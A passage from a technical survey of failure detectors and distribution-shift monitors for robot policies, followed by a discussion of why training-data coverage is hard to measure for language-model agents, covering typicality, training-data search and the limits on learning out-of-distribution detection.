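for some minimum density $c$. In practice, engineers know neither quantity. They have to estimate $p$, and $c$ depends on the task, since placing a mug on a wide shelf probably takes fewer examples than fitting a peg into a hole. Monitors therefore rely on substitutes, such as the distance to the demonstrations or erratic behaviour by the policy.

### How small errors add up

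A rough calculation shows how much it matters that an imitating robot's errors compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is inside the covered region. If it recovered from every error immediately, a run of $T$ steps would contain $\varepsilon T$ errors on average. In the worst case, the first error takes the robot out of the region for good, and every step from then on is bad. The expected number of bad steps is then

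$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

A policy with a 1% error rate makes an average of one error in a 100-step run if it always recovers, but has about 37 bad steps if it never does. For a policy that never recovers, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the average number of bad steps, as long as errors are rare enough that most runs have none.

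Real policies fall between these extremes. Demonstrations that include recoveries widen the covered region because they show the policy what to do after a mistake. But a check at the start of a run is not enough in either case, since a robot can begin in a familiar state and leave the covered region later.

### Distance and density in a robot's state

A robot's state consists of numbers such as joint angles, the opening of the gripper and the positions of objects. Distances between these numbers have a physical meaning. If an arm reaches 80 cm from its shoulder, turning the shoulder by one degree moves the hand about 1.4 cm, and the right command usually changes only slightly. (Contact is an exception, because a millimetre can decide whether a peg enters its hole.)

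Camera images need more work. A neural network first compresses each image into a list of features, and the monitor compares these. For example, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, describe a robot's state with 149 numbers, of which 128 come from the camera and 21 from the robot's own body. They reduce the camera features to the directions in which the demonstrations vary most, then measure how far a new image lies from the average demonstration:

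$$d_M = \sqrt{(\phi-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi-\mu)}$$

Here $\phi$ contains the features of the new image, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features across the demonstrations. The covariance describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where the demonstrations varied little.

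How well these distances work depends on the features. A network may discard a difference that matters, as happened with the image classifier whose features for dogs and cats overlapped, or it may register a lighting change that doesn't affect the task. Density is also hard to estimate when there are many features and few demonstrations.

### A score learned from successful runs

Demonstrations normally all succeed, so one way to detect failures is to look for departures from them. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* with FAIL-Detect, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. This is useful because failures vary so much. In one simulated task, a policy that had to put a square nut on a peg sometimes dropped the nut, sometimes left it tilted, and sometimes never picked it up.

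FAIL-Detect first turns each observation into a score. Xu and colleagues tested several scores, and the most consistent one, which they call logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations into random noise. Let $O$ be an observation, made up of camera features and the robot's own measurements, and let $Z$ be a sample of standard Gaussian noise. The points on the straight line between them are

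$$O[s] = O + s(Z-O), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The network $f$ learns to predict the direction $Z - O$ from a point on this line and the value of $s$. For a new observation, the monitor takes one step from the start of the line and uses the squared length of the result as the score:

$$\hat{Z} = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2$$

Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that $\hat{Z}$ is improbable under the Gaussian noise distribution, and so that the observation is unusual. One can also read the score as a prediction error. If the noise is independent of the observation, the ideal prediction at the start of the line is $-O$, which makes the score zero. A high score then means that the network predicted badly, as networks tend to do on inputs far from their training data.

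The second stage sets a threshold that changes during the run. This is useful because the score may rise in every successful run at a particular moment, for example when the gripper closes. A constant threshold would have to be above that rise, so it could miss smaller warning signs at other times. The method divides a set of successful runs into two groups. The first gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step $t$ and a scale $s_t$ for the usual variation. For each run $j$ in the second group, the method finds the largest excess over the average:

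$$D_j = \max_t \frac{\text{score}_{j,t} - \mu_t}{s_t}$$

(The paper's appendix gives this difference with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since that would produce a lower limit.) If $h$ is the 95th percentile of these values, the threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h s_t$. Because this conformal calibration uses whole runs, a new successful run under the same conditions should stay below the threshold at every step with a probability of about 95%.

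The simulated tests covered four tasks, including moving a hammer from one arm to another and assembling a frame from several parts. Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm during the run to create unfamiliar conditions. They also used two real robot arms to fold a towel and clean up a spill. For unfamiliar conditions in these tests, they used a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula that appeared in no demonstration, and a cleaning towel of a new colour.

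They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Random guessing gets 50%. The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A single score chosen in advance would do somewhat worse, since the best one differed between settings. In simulation, logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons.

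On average, the fastest scores triggered an alarm before a successful run would have ended. Alarms often coincided with a visible event, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper, so they came early enough to stop the robot but not always to save the attempt. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step.

False alarms were a bigger problem on the real robots. When thresholds were calibrated in familiar conditions, most methods flagged too many runs that began in unfamiliar ones, in some cases nearly all the successful runs. Calibrating separately in each new setting helped, but this requires successful runs from that setting, which an operator does not have when the robot first encounters it. Xu and colleagues note that successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have reflected a real decline in quality. They also found that the learned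 scores sometimes depended more on simple measurements, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

### Consistent plans and progress on the task

Sentinel, the monitor in Agia's dissertation, relies on the policy's behaviour instead of its distance from the demonstrations. Many robot policies plan several actions at once, carry out the first few and then plan again. If each plan contains $h$ actions and the robot executes the first $k$, two successive plans overlap for $h-k$ steps and should agree on those steps. A policy that first plans to pass an obstacle on the left and then on the right may hit it.

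Comparing one plan with the next is unreliable, because these policies choose at random among reasonable plans. Sentinel therefore draws many plans at each point and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right), \qquad t = jk$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions under the earlier plans, $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ is their distribution under the later plans, and $\hat{D}$ is a statistical distance that is near zero when the two distributions agree. The monitor, called STAC, raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. Agia used 50 such runs for each simulated task.

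A policy can also be consistently wrong. The robot may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model classifies the run as normal or failing. OpenAI's GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia considers this acceptable because such failures develop slowly, whereas an erratic robot may knock something over at any moment. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of a video, it flagged every successful box-closing run as failing.

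The table gives results for the simulated boxes of unfamiliar sizes and for a real robot pushing a chair. Times are averages, measured from the start of the run.

| Task | Detector | Failures detected | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box closing | STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Box closing | Video check | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Box closing | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
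| Chair pushing | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Chair pushing | Video check | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Chair pushing | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

STAC works well on the boxes because those failures were mostly erratic. In other simulated tests, where failures were mostly steady, STAC detected only 44% of them, while the combination detected 93% and increased the false positive rate by 7 percentage points. The chair results come from ten successes and ten failures, so a single run changes a rate by 10 percentage points. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

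### Estimating whether the policy can still succeed

Ahmed and Begum designed their monitor, also called TAIL-Safe, to give such a warning and to correct the robot's course. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for the current state $s$ and the policy's chosen action $a$. A positive value means the policy should still be able to complete the task, and a negative value predicts failure.

The calculation starts with a score for the present moment. TAIL-Safe checks whether the target object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations (using the Mahalanobis distance above), and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp the object. It combines the three as

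$$h(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, s_i(s,a) - \tau$$

where the $s_i$ are the individual scores, $\tau$ is a learned threshold, and the weights $w_i$ come from a small network. The weights have to change during a run because the gripper must eventually block the camera's view of the object it is grasping. With equal weights, the score classified none of 152 successful runs as safe.

A good position now does not guarantee success later, so training works backwards from the end of each run. The last step gets a target of $+1$ if the run succeeded and $-1$ if it failed. Each earlier step gets

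$$y_t = \min\left(h(s_t,a_t),\; \gamma\, y_{t+1}\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

If a run fails, the step before the end gets a target of at most $-0.99$, and the step ten before the end gets at most about $-0.90$, even if $h$ was positive at both. In a successful run, a step gets a positive target only if $h$ stays positive from there on. The network that learns $Q$ from these targets therefore learns which situations tend to lead to failure under this policy.

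Ahmed and Begum needed examples of failure, which are risky to collect on a real robot, so they built a visual copy of the scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in this copy about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed. The policy had learned from 45 demonstrations per task.

When the value of a proposed action is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the action in small steps in the direction that increases $Q$ fastest, stopping when the value is no longer negative or after ten steps. (In the paper's overview, the correction starts when $Q$ approaches zero, but the method section gives zero as the trigger.) The correction can also override a person. In one demonstration, an operator steered the robot out of the safe region, and the system locked the operator's controls and brought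 the robot back.

The two tasks were picking up a particular sweet from a cluttered table and moving an object to a bowl. With displaced objects and unusual starting positions, the policy alone succeeded in 20–25% of runs. With TAIL-Safe it succeeded in every run, in simulation and on the real robot. As a detector, TAIL-Safe flagged 99.2% of failures and none of the successes among 270 runs.

These figures warrant caution. The 270 runs contain the same number of successes and failures as the set on which Ahmed and Begum trained the weighting network, so they may be the same runs. Some success rates also do not match the stated number of trials, since 25% of 50 runs would be 12.5. The simulated copy had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. The value of $Q$ becomes unreliable beyond the displacements used in training, so TAIL-Safe's own coverage is also limited.

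The main text of the paper reports a warning 410 milliseconds before failure, but an appendix gives 23 milliseconds. At 20 commands per second, 410 milliseconds leaves time for about eight commands, while 23 milliseconds is less than half the interval between two commands and too short for even an automatic correction. Neither is long enough for a person to take over. The lane-keeping rules allow a driver at least ten seconds.

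### Familiar failures and unfamiliar successes

The success rates that Xu and colleagues report for one type of policy suggest that success depends only partly on how dense the training data are. Each figure in the table comes from at least 1,000 simulated runs.

| Task | Usual camera position | Camera raised during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a bin | 98% | 84% |
| Moving a hammer between arms | 85% | 63% |
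| Assembling a frame | 77% | 53% |

The unfamiliar view made every task harder, so novelty helps predict failure. But a monitor that predicted failure only from whether the camera had moved would raise false alarms in 84% of the can runs and miss the 23% of frame assemblies that failed with the usual camera.

These failures under familiar conditions may still have occurred in unfamiliar states, because a run that begins like a demonstration can leave the covered region after a few small errors. Checking this would require measuring density at every step of the failed runs. Ahmed and Begum state that policies often fail within their training distribution because they are very sensitive to the starting position and never fit the demonstrations perfectly. But their tests moved objects away from the demonstrated positions, so the tests don't isolate failures within the training distribution either.

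For comparison, they trained five copies of the policy from different random starting points and used disagreement between the copies as a warning of failure. This is a common way to measure epistemic uncertainty, since copies trained on the same data should agree where the data are plentiful. The disagreement predicted failure barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.525, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. More of the same training data might not correct an error that all five copies share.

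Training data can also contain situations that the policy never mastered. Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMP*, object that standard detectors treat the training distribution as the safe one. Their four-legged robot with an arm learned by trial and error in simulation, so its training included commands that it tried and failed to carry out. The objection applies less to policies trained only on successful demonstrations, but it is relevant to any system that learns partly from its own attempts.

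Cheng and colleagues instead train a network to estimate the probability that the robot can remain safe indefinitely after a given command. The system represents each command as a point whose distance from the origin grows as the estimated safety falls. If a point lies beyond a chosen radius, the system replaces the command with a similar but safer one by moving the point back to that radius. When the arm's target was behind the robot, where training had rarely placed it, this raised the share of simulated runs without a dangerous event from 4.7% to 46.9%, but the hand was still 79 cm from its target on average. A smaller radius raised the share of safe runs to 82.5% and the average distance to 102 cm, so the robot stayed safe partly by not carrying out the command.

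Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran a more controlled test of unfamiliar images. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. They ran it on five simulated tasks, 20 times each, and altered only the image that reached the policy. The starting positions, physics, instruction and success criterion stayed the same, so any difference in the results had to come from how the policy responded to the changed image.

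With unaltered images, OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 runs. A black rectangle over part of the image reduced this to 17. But when Mahato and Ren changed the colour balance, the policy succeeded in all 100 runs. They do not explain why a distortion would eliminate the 43 failures seen without it, and all the runs used one random seed, so somebody should repeat this result before anyone relies on it. If it holds, it would be a clear case of an unfamiliar input that did no harm.

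Mahato and Ren argue that a robot monitor should not target novelty alone, because an unusual image may be harmless and a familiar one may precede a failure. They did not test a novelty detector, so this is a premise of their study rather than a result. They also cite the system-level account by Sinha and colleagues, which covers how time steps depend on one another, how the policy's actions affect its later observations, and what the components around the policy do. On that account, an unusual image matters only to the extent that it changes how the whole system performs.

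Their own monitor is a linear classifier trained on the activity of one of the policy's internal layers, recorded at each step, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs with the black rectangle, it separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the actions changed when the image was slightly disturbed scored 0.496, no better than chance.

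The classifier's test was easy because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the disturbance was a shifted camera image instead of a rectangle, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The monitor also raised alarms too often for practical use. Even with the threshold set so that 95% of steps in ordinary runs fell below it, the monitor issued more than three separate warnings per ordinary run.

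### Predicting the result of a proposed action

A score based only on the current observation also cannot distinguish between actions the robot might take next. A robot holding a plate above a stack may be about to lower it gently or let go too early, but the camera image is the same in both cases, so the score is too. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by predicting the outcome of the proposed action.

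Their monitor, ReAP, first learns to recognise failure from images, using both successful and failed runs. Every image in a successful run gets a target risk of 0. In a failed run of $T$ steps, the target at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

which rises steadily from 0 to 1. This is crude, since a robot may be doing well until it suddenly drops something, but it means that nobody has to mark the moment when each failure began. The network compresses each image into a short list of features and computes the risk from them.

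A second network uses these features and the policy's next few proposed actions to predict what the features will be after the robot carries out those actions. The part of the first network that computes risk then scores the predicted features. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold, which Liu and colleagues calibrate on successful runs.

The proposed actions contribute to the prediction. On OpenVLA, the predictor alone reached a balanced accuracy of 76.4%. This fell to 66.5% when Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed actions with actions from another run of the same task, and to 60.3% when they retrained the predictor with every action set to zero.

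They also ran the earlier monitors on newer policies. The table gives balanced accuracy in simulation, averaged over five alarm settings. The column headings are the robot policies. STAC could not run on OpenVLA in this comparison.

| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (from Sentinel) | – | 57.8% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| logpZO (from FAIL-Detect) | 53.1% | 86.2% | 77.5% | 56.1% |
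| ReAP | 77.0% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 77.9% |

The novelty score did almost as well as ReAP on two policies and only slightly better than chance on the other two. STAC did much worse here than in Agia's experiments, although this comparison left out Sentinel's video check. A monitor's accuracy on one policy is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. ReAP also had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from failed runs and the other two monitors did not.

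On OpenVLA, a monitor called FIPER, which combines the novelty of the observation with uncertainty about the action, was slightly more accurate than ReAP, at 80.8%. But FIPER raised its first alarm, on average, 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP (both averages count a missed failure as 100%). An operator who needs time to intervene may prefer ReAP's earlier warning despite its slightly lower accuracy.

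On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. Its predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needed to choose its actions. Collecting the failed policy runs that the monitor learns from is a larger burden than this delay. Because the predictor is a learned network, its forecasts will probably be less reliable for actions and scenes unlike those in its training runs.

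## Why training coverage is hard to measure in text

Monitors for robots estimate training coverage by comparing the robot's state with the demonstrations. A language model agent's state is mostly text, such as customers' messages, database records and web pages, which makes the same comparison much harder.

### The number of possible texts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 100 tokens, about the length of a short complaint, is

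$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

Nearly all possible 100-token texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be $10^{100}$ plausible texts. A training set of five trillion tokens contains at most $5 \times 10^{12}$ different passages of that length. Almost every long customer message is therefore new, and a detector that flagged every message without an exact match in the training data would flag nearly all of them.

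Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, measured how soon ordinary writing departs from a large collection of text. They built a search index of 360 billion tokens and took other documents that were not in it. At each position in these documents, they looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that occurred anywhere in the collection. The median was only six tokens. (They had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, which shortens the matches somewhat.)

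Match length is still informative. Looking up what had followed the longest match favoured the correct next token 47% of the time, and more than 75% of the time when the match was at least 15 tokens long. A long match therefore suggests that the text is well covered, but a short one is a poor warning of failure, because short matches are normal and language models handle most such text well.

### New points outside the training data

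A model may not need an exact match for a new text if the text lies somewhere between texts it has seen. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) examined a precise version of this idea in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They say a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, meaning the new point is a weighted average of training points, and extrapolates when it lies outside. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

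The hull captures few new points when the data have many dimensions, because a new point only has to be extreme in one direction to fall outside. For $N$ training points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 as $d$ grows if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if $N$ is smaller than this. The threshold is about $10^{13}$ points for 100 dimensions and $6 \times 10^{27}$ for 200, although the theorem describes a limit, so these numbers are only a guide.

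Balestriero and colleagues compared images using the internal features of a trained network. In all three datasets they tested, fewer test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images when more features were used. With ten features chosen at random, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull. With 30 of the 512 features, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and to 1% or less for the other two datasets. Since networks classify such images well, being outside the hull is not a reliable sign that a model will fail.

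In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the relevant space has fewer dimensions. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce data to a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them. Most test points lay inside the hull in the compressed space. This is compatible with the result from Balestriero and colleagues, who had shown that even points along a single curve behave like high-dimensional data if the curve winds through many dimensions, because an autoencoder can straighten such a curve. But Bonnasse-Gahot also concludes that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion, so neither paper offers a usable measure of coverage.

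### Which training data to compare with

Training coverage can refer to either the pretraining or the post-training data. Plaut suggests that distribution shift relative to the post-training data may be easier to study, because the pretraining data are vast and usually unpublished.

The developers of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, publish all their training data, so the sizes are known. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give these figures for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2:

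| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training, a further stage on a smaller collection | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

Only about one training token in 2,900 comes from post-training, so a score based on all the training data would mostly reflect pretraining. Suppose a customer pastes a court summons into the refund chat. The model can probably read it, because court documents are common on the web, but there may be no post-training example in which an agent receives a summons and has to decide what to do. A score based on all the training data would rate the summons as familiar. A score based on post-training data alone might flag it, but might also flag many harmless topics that the model knows well from pretraining.

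### Searching the training data

OLMoTrace lets a user search this whole collection for passages from a model's response. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts passages with the same beginning next to each other, so a program can find them quickly by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. A single search from each position in the response finds the longest match that starts there. OLMoTrace keeps the matches whose tokens are jointly least common and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens.

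In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. This is useful evidence that training covered the step. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of a response, since the model might have produced the same words without it.

A failed search is harder to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable and function names. Each new name interrupts an exact match. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. It outscored the other method on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. The same problem would arise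 at the shop if a customer sent a standard complaint with a new order number and an unusual product name.

The amount of data is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index of 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, that is 44% as large as the text. They estimate that one server could index all of Common Crawl, a public archive of about a petabyte of web text, in 1,200 days, and that 1,500 servers could do it in 19 hours.

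They used the index to check whether test questions for language models had leaked onto the web. For each question or reading passage, they took 50-character strings starting at successive words and calculated the share that occurred in the collection:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings found at least once}}{\text{number of strings}}$$

An item counted as clean if $\eta$ was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. Up to 40% of the items in SQuAD, a reading test, were contaminated. This kind of partial matching tolerates small changes better than a search for the whole text, but it still misses paraphrases and translations.

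If a model's training data is unpublished, a search of the public web can only show that a text was available for training. The developer may have filtered the text out, or trained the model on private data that outsiders cannot search.

### Probable texts can be unfamiliar

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so an obvious detector would flag texts with a low probability. It wouldn't need to search the training data, because the model's probabilities already reflect that data. But treating probability as familiarity has two problems.

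Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that generative models, which learn to assign probabilities to whole images, can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kinds they were trained on. They trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and new photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464, where a lower number means a more probable image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the probability of a typical animal or vehicle. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way.

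Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But the person will almost certainly see some tails, because so many sequences contain them. About 17 trillion sequences have exactly 10 tails, and together these have a probability of 13%. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would never flag 100 heads, even though that result would be a good reason to suspect a different coin.

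The sequences that a source normally produces form its typical set. A sequence $x_1, \dots, x_N$ belongs to this set if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average improbability of what the source produces, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For the coin, $H$ is 0.47 bits per toss. A sequence with 90 heads matches this exactly, while 100 heads give only 0.15 bits per toss and fall outside the set.

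The same thing happens with continuous data. In a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ standard deviations away from it. If the centre represents a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but no sample will look like it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test in a later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They average $-\log p$ over a batch of new inputs and flag the batch if the result is too far above or below the average for the training data. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar data. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from the first paper.

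Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their probability fails when they are about as probable as familiar ones. The results for the same pair of datasets also varied greatly with the kind of generative model. Unfamiliar text can also receive a high probability. If a web page repeats a sentence a thousand times, a language model will predict most of the page with high confidence, even if the refund agent has never handled such a page. Perplexity, a common score based on the average improbability of a text's tokens, can therefore be low for a strange input.

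The other problem is that even a perfect model of the familiar data contains no information about the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is out of distribution are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are out of distribution. A model of the training data estimates only the denominator of the last fraction.

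Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and centred at 0 for familiar inputs and at 2 for unfamiliar ones. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Using the measurement itself as the score gives 0.921. The density detector does worse because it flags very low values, which almost always come from familiar inputs, but someone who has seen only familiar data cannot know this.

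### Distances between texts

For a robot, a small change in position usually calls for only a small change in the command. Text has no comparable scale. On a Unix computer, `rm -r old*` deletes the files and folders whose names begin with "old", but `rm -r old *`, with one extra space, deletes almost everything in the current folder. Conversely, "The kettle arrived cracked" and its Portuguese translation, "A chaleira chegou rachada", share few words or letters but require the same response from the refund agent.

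Developers usually replace the characters with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This works well for the two complaints. But the two commands are both short instructions to delete files, so their embeddings may be too similar to tell apart unless the network learned how a space changes their effect.

Plaut discusses this problem for X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply for any spot above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar, while a more suitable encoding would place them far apart. Plaut notes that an agent does not need explicit access to such an encoding if it can recognise unfamiliar situations in some other way. He considers it a key open question whether standard detectors in effect compute similarity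 in a suitable space. A later section covers the proofs that depend on the answer.

An ideal encoding would place two situations close together only when the same action is right in both. Building one would require much of the knowledge the agent was supposed to learn in training. A general-purpose embedding is therefore unlikely to meet this standard for every task, although one may be good enough for a narrow job such as sorting complaints.

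Li and colleagues tested four image classifiers, measuring unfamiliarity by the Mahalanobis distance between internal features. When they kept only the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from a particular set of unfamiliar ones, the detection AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar set made detection of other sets worse. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive therefore cannot know which features to use.

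The features omitted some differences between familiar and unfamiliar images, so even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both could not fully separate the two using these features. Larger models reduced the problem, but slowly. Even for the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale image data, indistinguishable features caused an error of more than 5% that no detector using those features could remove. The slow improvement is still the most encouraging response to the encoding problem, since larger models learn more useful distinctions.

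An online forum thread, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, describes how the encoding can fail even if the training data cover it completely. One participant suggested stopping a factory robot whenever an autoencoder cannot compress what the robot sees. If the robot opened an emergency exit, the daylight and sky would compress badly, so the robot would stop. Another participant replied that a new machine might compress well because it looked like the old ones, even if it behaved quite differently. The system would then mistake the new scene for a familiar one. In the refund chat, a carefully worded fraudulent claim might have an embedding close to those of many honest claims.

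### When detection cannot be learned

A better encoding or more data might solve some of these problems, but no algorithm can overcome certain limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what a detector can learn when its training data contain only familiar inputs. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

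Let $h$ be a detector, $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ its average loss on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its average loss on unfamiliar ones. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, learnability requires

$$\min_h \left[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\min_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The condition requires that the best possible performance on familiar inputs be achievable together with the best possible performance on unfamiliar ones. The paper uses the infimum, which also covers cases where no detector reaches the lowest value exactly.

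Suppose honest customers always send the message "My kettle is cracked", and a new group of fraudsters sends exactly the same words. A detector that never flags the message makes no errors on honest customers, and one that always flags it makes no errors on fraudsters, so the lowest possible error rate on each group alone is zero. If half the messages come from fraudsters, however, any detector that reads only the message is wrong half the time. The best decision depends on the share of fraudsters, which cannot be estimated from training data on honest customers alone. Fang and colleagues use overlaps of this kind to prove that detection is not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible. Their result holds for any family of detectors that can divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar in more than one way.

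Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under the following conditions:

- For every possible input, at least one detector in the family would flag it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on the number of different inputs that a detector in the family may accept as familiar.

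A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a family of classifiers can learn from labelled examples. In out-of-distribution detection it is an obstacle, because a family with limited flexibility cannot represent every boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For some distributions, reducing errors on familiar inputs means making more errors on unfamiliar ones, and the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar ones.

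The last condition does not strictly apply to texts of limited length, since there are finitely many of them. But Fang and colleagues show that when the number of inputs is finite and there is one familiar class, the family must still contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. For 100-token texts, this amounts to a separate decision for each of the $10^{470}$ strings.

They also prove a version for detectors that rank inputs and are judged by AUROC. If the family of rankings has VC dimension $d$ and can rank any chosen input as the least familiar, detection is not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches

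$$(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$$

Even for a $d$ of one trillion, this is only about $10^{15}$, far fewer than the number of short texts.

These theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not useful detectors for particular kinds. Fang and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable if, for each one, a single detector comes close to the lowest loss both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. This condition is more plausible when the unfamiliar inputs are clearly different, as when a refund agent receives computer code instead of complaints. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

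Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that the standard of success is too strict. Uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case considered. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the required amount vary by case. This is a substantial reply to the claim that detection is impossible, but an operator who doesn't know which case applies may not know when the detector has been trained on enough data.

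### Narrower questions for a detector

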